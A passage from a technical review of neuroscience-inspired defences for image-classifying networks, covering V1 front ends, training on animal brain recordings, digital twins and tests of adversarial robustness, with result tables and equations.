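A correlation of 0.85 means V1 scores explained about 72% of the variation in robustness, far more than the 13% that average neural scores explained in the later comparison of 118 networks. Averaging over brain areas may account for the difference, since V1 responses to textures were among the best individual predictors in that comparison. Attack resistance may be correlated with a good match to early visual cortex but not with brain-likeness in general.

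### Filters, cells and noise

Dapello and colleagues built VOneNets by replacing the first block of an ordinary convolutional network with a model of V1. Training adjusts everything after the V1 model, which stays fixed. The V1 model filters the image, performs a simple calculation for each cell, and then adds noise.

The filters are Gabor filters, small patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges:

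$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_r^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y_r^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x_r + \varphi)$$

Here $x_r$ and $y_r$ are the image coordinates rotated to the angle of the stripes, $f$ is the number of stripes per degree of the visual field, $\varphi$ sets where the stripes fall within the patch, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the patch. A filter responds strongly where the image contains stripes or an edge that matches its angle and width.

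Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' angles, stripe widths and patch sizes at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkeys. The resulting filters vary much more than those an ordinary network learns. The model treats a 224-pixel image as 8 degrees wide, so a filter tuned to two stripes per degree repeats every 14 pixels. The V1 model's filters are 25 pixels wide, whereas the first filters in ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, are only 7 pixels wide, too narrow for one full repeat.

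Next come two types of cell, 256 channels of each. If $s_\varphi$ is the output of a filter, the responses are

$$\text{simple} = \max(0,\, s_\varphi), \qquad \text{complex} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{s_\varphi^2 + s_{\varphi+90^\circ}^2}$$

A simple cell passes on positive outputs and turns negative ones into zero, so its response depends on exactly where a pattern's stripes fall. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes sit a quarter of a cycle apart. Suppose a striped pattern gives the first filter an output of $A\cos\psi$, where $\psi$ depends on the position of the pattern's stripes. The second filter then gives $A\sin\psi$, up to its sign. Because $\cos^2\psi + \sin^2\psi = 1$, the complex cell's response is $A/\sqrt{2}$ wherever the stripes fall. The simple cell's response to the same pattern varies between 0 and $A$ as the stripes move.

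The last step imitates the way real V1 cells vary from one viewing of a picture to the next: the variance of a cell's spike count is about equal to its mean. The model therefore adds random noise to each response $R$:

$$R_{\text{noisy}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu = R,\ \sigma^2 = R)$$

This matches the brain only if the responses are on the same scale as spike counts. Dapello and colleagues rescaled them so that the average response to a picture was 0.324 spikes, the figure for real V1 cells over 25 milliseconds. The noise on that response has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324} \approx 0.57$, so it is typically larger than the response. The network can still recognise objects because later layers pool many units. Averaging 100 units with the same response and independent noise would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.06.

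### Gains against attacks and ordinary distortions

Dapello and colleagues compared a ResNet50 that had the V1 front end with a plain ResNet50, a network given adversarial training, and a network trained on images with added noise and altered textures. The attack column averages results over six attacks, the strongest of which changed input values by up to 1/255. The distortion column averages results over 15 kinds of everyday damage, such as blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

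| Network | Attacks | Distortions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| With V1 front end | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |
| Adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| Noise and altered textures | 17.3 | 52.6 | 74.1 |

The V1 front end protected against these attacks nearly as well as adversarial training did. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.9 points, compared with 13.2 for adversarial training, and it didn't require attacks during training. It also helped two other network designs.

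Accuracy on everyday distortions rose by only 1.2 points on average, and the results varied widely by type of distortion. Accuracy on pixelated images rose from 47.0% to 63.3%, while accuracy in fog fell from 43.6% to 30.1% and on low-contrast images from 38.8% to 28.5%. A designer of self-driving cars might well care more about fog than about attacks that people can't see.

### Removing one part at a time

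An advantage of a built-in model over a network trained on V1 recordings is that researchers can remove a single component and see what it was doing. Dapello and colleagues trained six altered versions, and the table shows how many percentage points each gained or lost compared with the full V1 front end.

| Change to the V1 model | Attacks | Distortions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
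| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No fine-stripe filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No broad-stripe filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter settings drawn evenly, not from V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Removing the noise erased 30.6 of the 34.7 points the network had gained over the plain ResNet50 under attack. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the same range, instead of from the monkey measurements, made almost no difference to how well the network resisted attacks.

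However, when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise alone to the first block of a plain ResNet50, they got less than half of the full improvement across attacks and distortions combined. Using the filters and the noise together gave a larger improvement than the sum of what each gave alone.

Noise might help by interfering with the attack, or by pushing the later layers during training to rely on patterns that survive disturbance. To separate these effects, the researchers trained the network with noise, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. The network kept about 70% of its gain against attacks. By a rough calculation from their figures, the filters alone account for about an eighth of the gain, noise during training for more than half, and noise during the test for the remaining 30%.

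Versions of VOneNet with and without noise predict V1 about equally well but differ enormously in robustness. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation between V1 score and robustness that inspired the design. The V1 score doesn't capture the effect of noise, which matters most in VOneNet, and something other than noise probably made the original 30 networks differ in robustness. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is far from resolved.

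### Results at standard attack strength

Dapello and colleagues used attacks that were weak by the field's standards so that they could still tell ordinary networks apart. But an attacker has no reason to stop at a change of 1/1020, because one four times as large is still practically invisible.

Su and Kempe, in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2022), tested the V1 front end on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, at its usual limit of 8/255. They also replaced the V1 model with a generic wavelet transform followed by plain noise of constant size. A wavelet is a small wave-like pattern, and the transform compares the image with such patterns at several sizes and angles. Its settings come from mathematics and need no animal data. Su and Kempe tuned only the amount of noise.

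| Network | Unaltered images | Standard attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| Wavelets, more noise | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Wavelets, less noise | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Under the standard attack, the V1 network kept 9.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 31.5%. Random guessing would give 10%, but an attack is designed to cause mistakes and can push accuracy well below that, so 9.5% still indicates a little robustness. The wavelet network with less noise was more than twice as robust as the V1 network. This is the fairest comparison, since the two are almost equally accurate on unaltered images.

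Gabor filters are a kind of wavelet, so both front ends break the image into local stripes at various angles. Su and Kempe removed the detail taken from monkeys. That detail mattered inside the V1 model, where replacing the brain-like noise, which grows with the response, with plain noise cut accuracy under the standard attack to almost zero. With wavelets, plain noise did much better than the brain-like noise. The V1 model's parts seem to be tuned to one another, but they are not the best such combination.

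Su and Kempe used a three-layer network and images 32 pixels wide, so their test did not directly repeat the original. But results on full-sized photographs agree with theirs. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2025), Piper, Oliveira and Marques trained their own VOneNet on ImageNet. It kept 30.4% accuracy when the limit was 1/255, and 1.2% when it was 4/255.

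### Why noisy defences are hard to test

VOneNet beat adversarial training over a considerable range of weak attacks but lost to it against stronger ones, so a study that reported results at only one attack strength could have ranked either defence first. Dapello and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting accuracy against attack strength in their supplementary results.

Random noise makes it harder to test whether a network is robust. An attack program has to work out how small changes to an image affect the network's output. If the output also changes at random, the program gets unreliable readings and may miss a damaging change. High accuracy under attack could therefore mean either that the network is robust or that the search failed.

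Su and Kempe's figures show this happening. AutoAttack is supposed to be the tougher test, and the adversarially trained network did score lower on it. But the noisy networks scored far higher on it, with the V1 network's score rising from 9.5% to 27.6%. A network is no more robust than its worst result, so AutoAttack must have missed mistakes that the other attack found. Someone who ran only AutoAttack would have concluded that the V1 network is more robust than the adversarially trained one. Each network's lower score is 9.5% for the V1 network, 24.8% for the better wavelet network and 26.2% for the adversarially trained network.

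*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that evaluators fix the randomness and confirm that their attack succeeds. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, they can bring the randomness back gradually and see how much it helps. Dapello and colleagues ran several controls of this kind. They adjusted their attack for the noise, and a much more thorough search lowered VOneNet's accuracy at the 1/255 limit only from about 29% to 26%, compared with 0.8% for the plain network. VOneNet's robustness to weak attacks therefore looks real.

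Defences may not need randomness at all. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that several random defences were no less robust after being converted into versions that always give the same answer for the same input. Randomness can even help an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a noisy network classifies an altered image correctly 90% of the time, independently on each try, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 tries is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

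This suggests training VOneNet with noise and switching the noise off after training. The developer would keep most of the gain against weak attacks, and the system would respond to the same image the same way every time, which would make it easier to check.

### Real V1 statistics, and the stages before V1

Two later studies by overlapping teams make a stronger case for biological detail. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) removed the noise and compared two V1 front ends on small photographs. One drew its filter settings from the monkey measurements, and the other drew them evenly from the same range. The even version was 8.72% less accurate on distorted images in relative terms, and it did worse on all 15 kinds of distortion. The version based on monkey data beat a plain network by 7.85%, also in relative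 terms, so the even version would have been slightly less accurate than the plain one.

Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to the filters that most influenced later layers. Uniform sampling produces many very small filters tuned to very fine stripes. These filters respond strongly, but real V1 has few of them.

The result shows that the monkey statistics work better than an even spread, but it does not establish the title's claim that they are necessary, because the study included no other non-biological design. It also included no tests against attacks. In the original ImageNet experiments, which included the noise, the same swap reduced accuracy on distorted images by only 1.1 points.

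Piper and colleagues extended the model in the other direction. Signals reach V1 from the retina through a relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and VOneNet leaves both out. Their EVNets add a stage that imitates them. It first adjusts for overall brightness:

$$x_{\text{adapted}} = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\bar{x}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average over the whole image. A pixel of 150 in an image that averages 100 becomes 0.5. If the light dims by half, the pixel falls to 75 and the average to 50, and the result is still 0.5. The stage then subtracts each point's surroundings from its centre, which brings out local differences, and scales the result by the contrast nearby. It also adds noise of its own. An automated search chose the settings so that the model's cells responded like those in the monkey thalamus.

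The main result is a robustness score that averages accuracy under attack, on distorted images, and on cartoons, sketches and other unusual renderings. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Robustness score | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 26.8 | 75.4 |
| VOneNet | 34.5 | 72.9 |
| EVNet | 36.1 | 70.4 |
| Plain ResNet50 with data augmentation | 36.5 | 76.0 |
| VOneNet with data augmentation | 42.1 | 74.0 |
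| EVNet with data augmentation | 42.7 | 72.0 |

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. EVNet scored 9.3 percentage points higher than the plain network, and EVNet with augmentation scored 6.2 points higher than augmentation alone. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), reports a larger gain of 18.5%, but that gain is relative and was measured only on small, distorted images.

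Most of the 9.3 points come from the V1 model, since the new stage adds only 1.6 points to VOneNet, or 0.6 with augmentation. Augmentation alone also scored slightly higher than EVNet alone, without losing accuracy on unaltered images. Nearly all of the 6.2-point gain comes from attacks, where accuracy rose from 14.3% to 30.7%, compared with a rise from 52.6% to 53.2% on distorted images. The gain is again confined to weak attacks; with a limit of 4/255, EVNet without augmentation was 3.0% accurate.

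### Biology or generic filtering and noise?

Piper and colleagues also removed parts of EVNet, and the results count against the idea that a closer match to V1 makes these networks robust. Removing the entire V1 model lowered the robustness score from 44.6 to 44.3. These scores are higher because the tests used only the weaker attacks. Removing the contrast adjustment made the network's cells noticeably less like V1 cells but left the score almost unchanged, at 44.4. Removing the colour pathway made the cells slightly more like V1 cells, but the score fell to 38.4, although losing colour would hurt any network.

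Filtering and noise can have the same combined effect in a front end with no model of V1. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, added plain noise to CIFAR-10 images and then smoothed them with a bilateral filter, a standard photo-editing tool that blurs fine detail but keeps edges sharp. Under an attack that accounted for the randomness, the filter alone raised accuracy from 0.2% to 1.2%, noise alone to 12.0%, and the two together to 18.9%. As in VOneNet, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains.

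Stalder and colleagues then combined this front end with adversarial training. Their network kept 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 73.7% for the previous best, with about 35% of the training computation. When the test allowed for randomness, accuracy fell to 73.0%, below the previous best, but most of the saving in computation remained. Stalder and colleagues suspect that part of the gain against larger changes comes from the filter obstructing the attack program.

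On this evidence, generic filtering and noise provide most of the protection against attacks. Measured V1 statistics are a good starting point for choosing filters and may help somewhat with everyday distortions, but no study has shown that filters based on them outperform a well-chosen generic alternative. Neuroscience still helped researchers find this combination. Dapello and colleagues arrived at it by copying V1, and Stalder and colleagues chose their filter and noise partly because human vision relies on shape and early visual cells are noisy.

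Copying the brain's noise more closely might still have benefits that plain noise does not. VOneNet gives every unit independent noise, whereas the noise in real cells is correlated. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, recorded how altered pictures of clothing shifted the activity in one layer of a small network. They then added noise with the same correlations and retrained the later layers on unaltered pictures. On pictures with strong motion blur, the network was 64% accurate with correlated noise, 29% with plain noise and 30% with none. Noise based on one attack also helped against other attacks. But noise based on one everyday distortion gave little or no protection against most others, so a designer would have to know in advance which distortions the system will encounter.

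## Training networks on recordings from animal brains

VOneNet's designers had to choose which features of V1 to copy, and noise turned out to matter most. Researchers can avoid that choice by training a network on recordings from real cells, so that the network learns whatever is useful in them. This approach can also be used for areas such as IT, which scientists do not understand well enough to build by hand.

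### A loss with two parts

Neural training adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss. The penalty grows as the activity in one of the network's layers departs from activity recorded in a brain:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{neural}}$$

When the weight $\alpha$ is zero, the network learns only from the labels, and when it is very high, the network learns to imitate the brain but learns little from the labels. The recordings are used only during training, so the finished network takes in a picture and gives a label like any other.

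One way to calculate the penalty is to predict each cell's response from the layer, using fitted weights, and measure the error. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, preferred to compare similarities between images, because fitted weights can hide large differences between a network and a brain. For each pair of images $i$ and $j$, they calculated how similar the two patterns of activity were in the brain and in the network, on a scale from −1 to 1. The penalty was

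$$L_{\text{neural}} = \left[\operatorname{arctanh}\big(S_{ij}^{\text{network}}\big) - \operatorname{arctanh}\big(S_{ij}^{\text{brain}}\big)\right]^2$$

where arctanh stretches the two ends of the scale. Suppose that a pair of images has a similarity of 0.5 in the brain and 0.9 in the network. The penalty is (1.47 − 0.55)² ≈ 0.85. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20, which raises its contribution to about 17. A network that guesses blindly among ten categories has a classification loss of only 2.3, so a weight of 20 pushes hard towards the brain.

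### Mouse V1

Li and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools make it possible to record about 8,000 cells at once. The mice could run on a treadmill with their heads held still while they looked at greyscale photographs for half a second each. A session covered 5,100 photographs, 100 of them shown ten times each and the rest once. A cell's response to a single showing is very noisy, so the researchers trained a small network to predict each cell's response and used its predictions in place of the raw data.

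They then trained an 18-layer network to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images while matching the mouse similarities. With the heaviest random noise on the test images, it was about 50% accurate, compared with about 20% for the same network trained only on labels. The network trained with the mouse data was slightly less accurate on clean images. In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues list a smaller gain of 22.5% at one noise level.

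The gain against deliberate attacks was much smaller. For each network, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 images that would cause a mistake. The table gives the median size of these changes, converted into steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file.

| Training | Change needed to fool the network |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.64 |
| Labels and similarities from another network | 0.71 |
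| Labels and shuffled mouse similarities | 0.77 |
| Labels and mouse similarities | 0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 7.4 |

Training on mouse data raised the change needed to fool the network by 36% over an undefended network, but an adversarially trained network withstood changes more than eight times as large. Li and colleagues' method roughly doubled the training time, but it helped against several kinds of attack without using any of them in training.

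More than half of the gain remained when they shuffled the similarities, which destroys any information about how a mouse sees particular images. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training the network on any second objective, since that makes it harder for training to settle on fragile patterns. *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019) reports a similar result for macaque V1. Matching the monkey data improved classification of new images, but randomised data with the same statistics worked about as well. That study tested accuracy and tolerance of wrong training labels, but not attacks.

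### Macaque V1

For *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), Safarani, Nix and colleagues recorded 458 V1 cells in two macaques over 32 sessions. The monkeys saw 24,075 greyscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each. As in the mouse study, they first trained a network to predict the cells' responses. They then trained a second network both to classify small photographs into 200 categories and to reproduce those predicted responses from one of its early layers.

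Instead of choosing the weight between the two tasks by hand, they let training adjust it:

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2} L_{\text{neural}} + \log \sigma_c + \log \sigma_n$$

The logarithms prevent training from shrinking the total loss toward zero by making $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$ very large. With them, the total loss is lowest when $\sigma_n^2$ equals the current neural loss and $\sigma_c^2$ equals twice the current classification loss. Each weighted loss then equals one half, so the two tasks contribute equally, but this balance is not guaranteed to be the best one for robustness.

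The network was trained without any distorted images, but it beat the ordinary version on 9 of 14 everyday distortions. It did better on noise, blur and digital damage such as compression, but not on weather such as fog and snow, where VOneNet also did poorly. Shuffling the responses removed the benefit completely, which is stronger evidence that the content of the recordings matters than the mouse study provides. Across 60 networks trained with different mixtures of the two tasks, those that predicted V1 better also tended to be more robust, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on clean images.

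Mineault and colleagues list the gain as 9.0%. This is probably a relative increase rather than nine percentage points, because Safarani and colleagues' overall score divides the new network's accuracy on each distortion by the ordinary network's and averages the results. A network that was 30% accurate would then rise to about 33%.

Another part of the experiment helps explain how recordings made with clean pictures could make a network robust to damaged ones. Safarani and colleagues trained the early layers of a network on distorted images until they responded to a damaged picture much as they did to the original. They then trained a second network to imitate the first one's responses, using only clean pictures, and it became almost as robust as the first. Responses to clean pictures evidently carry information about which features a robust system relies on. If two pictures share a fine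 texture but the robust network responds to them very differently, a network imitating it cannot base its own responses on that texture.

### Macaque IT and human-like errors

Activity in IT predicts very accurately which objects a monkey will recognise. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) therefore matched a late network layer to IT in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. They adjusted all of CORnet-S, a network whose main stages stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT, to raise the IT layer's centred kernel alignment (CKA) with the recordings while keeping the network's accuracy. Mineault and colleagues report that the training data came from 188 cells and 2,880 greyscale pictures.

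The dataset covered six macaques, and the researchers checked the match on animals whose recordings they had not used for training. They varied the training conditions to produce networks that resembled IT to different degrees. Comparing these networks comes closer to testing causation than a leaderboard does, because they share a design and differ in their training.

Networks that matched IT better also made errors more like people's. MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* reports that the network tended to succeed on the images where people succeed and fail where they fail. Of the three experiments, only this one tested whether mistakes became more human-like, and human-like mistakes would be easier for a supervisor to anticipate.

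The more IT-like networks also resisted attacks better. The roadmap lists an accuracy gain of 20.9% on pictures like those in the training set, against changes of up to 0.001, and 11.1% on a collection of everyday photographs, against changes of up to 0.002. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these limits are about a quarter and a half of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The comparison was again with a network that had no defence. Stronger attacks still fooled the IT-trained network. James DiCarlo, who led the research, told MIT News that they can fool people too.

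Both improvements carried over to new styles of image but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training set. This is a serious limit for a safety method, because if a car maker's recordings included no responses to bicycles, the training might not improve the car's perception of bicycles. Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets, whose cost depends on how much recording is needed to capture a visual area.

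### Digital twins

The networks that stood in for real cells in the two V1 experiments are simple digital twins. A digital twin is a network trained to predict how recorded neurons would respond to any stimulus. Once its predictions are accurate, researchers can show it millions of pictures that no animal has seen.

Most twins have two parts. A shared core turns the image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and every neuron $n$ has its own readout, a set of weights $w_n$ that combines those features into a predicted response:

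$$\hat{r}_n(x) = w_n^\top \phi(x) + b_n$$

where $b_n$ is the neuron's baseline. Training adjusts the core and all the readouts together, and it can also take account of things like pupil size. Neurons from many animals can share a core, so each new recording improves it, and a good core makes the next animal quicker to model. Mineault and colleagues describe one built from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. With it, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave predictions as good as 76 minutes did when researchers trained a twin on that mouse alone.

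To estimate how much recording a good twin needs, Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies. They measured success by the share of explainable variance that a twin predicts, meaning the variation in a neuron's responses that is left after subtracting random noise. This share followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of recording time $t$:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \log t + c)}}$$

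Extending the curves to 80% gave the following times.

| Area | Projected recording time |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 2.8 hours |
| Mouse V1 | 8.3 hours |
| Macaque V4 | 25.7 hours |

A single session with current electrodes lasts three or four hours at most, which is just enough for macaque V1, while V4 would take several days of recording from the same cells. These projections are rough because the studies used different pictures and processed their data differently. They also mostly tested the twins on images like those used in training, which is the easiest case.

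The times also apply mainly to the readouts. If the core lacks a feature that a neuron responds to, recording more from that neuron won't supply it. In the roadmap's fit to one set of mouse data, the core improved far more slowly than the readouts, with a slope of 0.15 compared with 1.13. By that estimate, the core would need $2^{1.13/0.15}$, or about 185, times as much data to improve as much as a readout does when its data doubles. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles every 1.6 years with imaging and every 5.2 years with electrodes. At those rates, a 185-fold increase would take about 12 years with imaging and 39 with electrodes, although laboratories can reach it sooner by pooling their recordings.

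Work from 2025 suggests that 80% is too low a bar for safety, at least when the test uses ordinary images. Mineault and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a network purely to imitate neural data at scale and then attacked it. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* reports something close to that test, using models that predict activity in high-level areas of the human visual cortex. All of the models predicted activity well for new photographs, with correlations above 0.46. Yet image changes of at most 3/255, too small for people to see, often altered their predictions dramatically. Models like these usually start from an ordinary image network, so they may inherit its weaknesses.

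The models also differed about 12 times as much in their sensitivity to attack as in their accuracy. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models with similar scores for predicting IT cells can perform differently on tests aimed at those cells. The roadmap's hours are better read as a minimum, because a twin could reach 80% on schedule and still lack the robustness that made the brain worth copying.

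### A robust network in place of the brain

Even a perfect twin would be little use to developers if making a network match a robust system's activity protected it less well than existing defences. Mineault and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they could record everything. They replaced the brain with a small artificial network, the "teacher", which they had made robust through adversarial training on a lot of data. The task was to classify computer-generated one-dimensional signals, each a simplified version of a handwritten digit.

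They then trained "student" networks on less data. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels, while others also had to match the teacher's similarities between clean examples at three layers, much as Li and colleagues' network had to match the mouse's. For comparison, the researchers trained other students adversarially. With the smallest training set, the students' accuracy under attack was as follows:

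| Student's training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and matched similarities | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching gained 17 points, about three-quarters of what adversarial training gained, without training the student on any attacked examples. A developer who can run adversarial training would still do better with that, and adding matching to it gained at most one more point. Mineault and colleagues note that even one point is useful, since gaining it through adversarial training alone could take about twice the computing power.

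In some ways the simulation is a best case for neural data. The researchers could read the teacher's activity without noise at every layer they wanted to match, while the macaque studies had recordings from a few hundred cells in one area. But the simulation may also underestimate how much neural data can help. The teacher's robustness came from adversarial training, which could be applied directly to the student, so the student had little to gain from matching the teacher. Matching a brain that is robust for other reasons might help more.

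Most of the animal experiments measured their gains against undefended networks, but Mineault and colleagues argue that the comparison relevant to safety is with the best existing defences. Li and colleagues did report results for adversarial training, which was far more effective than training on neural data. They suggested that combining the two might give a stronger defence than either alone.

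### How noise erases the benefit

When Mineault and colleagues repeated the simulation with photographs from CIFAR-10, matching again made the student more robust. They then added noise to the teacher's activity. The benefit shrank as the noise grew and eventually disappeared.

Noise does this partly by flattening the similarities that the student has to match. If each measured response is the true response plus independent noise, then roughly

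$$S_{\text{measured}} \approx S_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

Suppose the noise variance is four times the signal variance. A pair of images with a true similarity of 0.6 then has a measured similarity of about 0.12, and a pair at 0.1 measures about 0.02, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. If the random error in each measurement is also around 0.1, the measurements barely indicate which pair the brain treats as more alike, and training pushes the student towards a mostly random target.

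The mouse recordings had this problem. Li and colleagues estimated the true similarities from the 100 photographs that the mice had seen ten times. Similarities from single viewings correlated with these estimates at only 0.39, compared with 0.73 for similarities from the predictive model. A network trained on the raw similarities did not show the same gain in robustness as one trained on the model's similarities.

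Showing every photograph ten times would also cut the noise variance to a tenth, but recording time is limited, and a session of 6,000 viewings would then cover 600 photographs instead of 5,100. A predictive model avoids most of this repetition because it learns each cell's preferences from thousands of pictures, so the noise in any one viewing has little effect.

The drawback is that the network then learns from a model of the mouse, so whatever the model fails to predict is lost. The model is also a small convolutional network, and some of what the other network learns from it might come from the model's design.

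### Do the recordings mainly teach networks to ignore fine detail?

Neural training might work simply by making networks rely more on broad shapes than on fine detail, rather than by giving them any special skill of the brain. Broad shapes are carried by low spatial frequencies, meaning few light-dark cycles across a given width, and fine detail by high ones. Pixel noise and many adversarial changes are strongest at high frequencies, so a network that relies on broad shapes should resist both.

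In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on networks trained with the mouse and macaque V1 data. They made hybrid images that combined the coarse part of one picture with the fine part of another, such as the broad shape of a dog with the detail of a truck. By moving the boundary between coarse and fine, they found the frequency at which a network was equally likely to give either picture's label. The lower this frequency, the less of the coarse picture the network needs to choose that picture's label. They also measured the average size of the change needed to make a network put an image in a randomly chosen wrong category.

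| Network | Change needed (steps of 1/255) | Balance point in hybrid images |
|---|---|---|
| Without mouse data | 1.34 | 0.528 |
| With mouse data | 3.09 | 0.371 |
| Without macaque data | 1.93 | 0.426 |
| With macaque data | 2.64 | 0.376 |

Both kinds of neural data shifted the networks towards coarse information, and the shift was about three times as large for the mouse data. The mouse-trained network also gained more resistance to attacks. These gains are larger than in the 2019 test partly because the attacks had to force a particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing any mistake. Even so, the mouse-trained network typically failed against attacks far weaker than 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

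Mice have blurry vision. Their V1 cells prefer patterns that repeat about 2.7 times over the height of the images used in the mouse experiment, compared with 16.3 times over the height of the images used for macaques. The mouse data may have helped largely because mice cannot see fine detail. But the two experiments also used different networks, images and penalties, so species is not the only possible reason for the difference in results.

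If blurry vision explains the gain in robustness, developers do not need recordings from mice to get it. Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of an ordinary network and trained it on CIFAR-10. The blur was 1.5 pixels wide, which by a standard formula reduces independent pixel noise to about a fifth of its size and leaves broad shapes mostly intact. The network stayed about 90% accurate on clean images, and the researchers describe its robustness as comparable to that of more elaborate methods. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) proposes an equally simple substitute, which is to train on similarities calculated directly from the images' pixels. These have a correlation of 0.83 with the similarities that Li and colleagues' mouse model produced in 2019.

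A preference for coarse information might also explain some of the earlier correlations between brain-likeness and robustness. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks have frequency preferences closer to those of macaque V1 than non-robust networks do. If so, brain-likeness and robustness could increase together without any deeper similarity between the network and the brain.

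The explanation fits the macaque results less well. The attacks that fooled the macaque-trained network were only slightly coarser than those that fooled the ordinary one. Safarani and colleagues had also checked whether frequency was enough to explain the robustness. They reconstructed noisy pictures from the activity in the trained layer and compared them with the original noisy pictures, filtered to have exactly the same mix of frequencies. The reconstructions had less background noise and clearer edges, and they put more emphasis on the parts of a scene that tend to draw people's eyes. Safarani and colleagues caution that this emphasis might accompany the robustness without causing it.

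Blurring is also a limited defence. Too much blurring removes information the network needs, and blurring doesn't protect against fog, which is itself a coarse pattern. In the 2023 study, a preference for low frequencies explained robustness less well on ImageNet's larger photographs than on tiny ones.

That study did not cover the networks trained on IT, which made fewer errors under attack and whose errors became more like people's. Blur alone seems less likely to produce both effects, but researchers would have to compare IT-trained networks with blurred ones to find out. Shao, Ren and colleagues raise the same question about human data in a conference presentation. They report that matching networks to human brain activity also makes them more robust, and that the mechanism is still unclear.

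## Testing attack-resistant networks against monkeys and people

The case for copying primate vision depends on the assumption that primates see more robustly than the best networks do. This is hard to test fairly because an attack program finds damaging changes by tracing a network's output back to its input, and nobody can do that with a brain. Researchers therefore tested animals and people mostly with random noise or with changes designed to fool some other system, both of which are weaker than an attack designed for the system being tested. More recent studies avoid this problem by using an attack-resistant network as a stand-in for the brain.

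### Attacking neurons in a monkey

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, aimed attacks at 21 recording sites in a monkey's IT. A site picks up the combined activity of several neighbouring neurons. For each site $i$, they measured how far the worst small change to a picture moves the response:

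$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to picture $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered pictures. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts neurons and network units on the same scale.

The size of a change, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If input values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes each of its three colour values by 1, so the change has size √3 ≈ 1.7. A change of size 1 spread evenly over a standard 224 × 224 pixel image moves each value by only 1/388, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

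To find the worst changes, Guo and colleagues built a model of the sites from an adversarially trained ResNet50. Each day they searched for the changes that the model predicted would have the largest effect. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for a tenth of a second each, then retrained the model on the responses. At size 1, the changes had 2.7 times as much effect on the sixth day as on the second.

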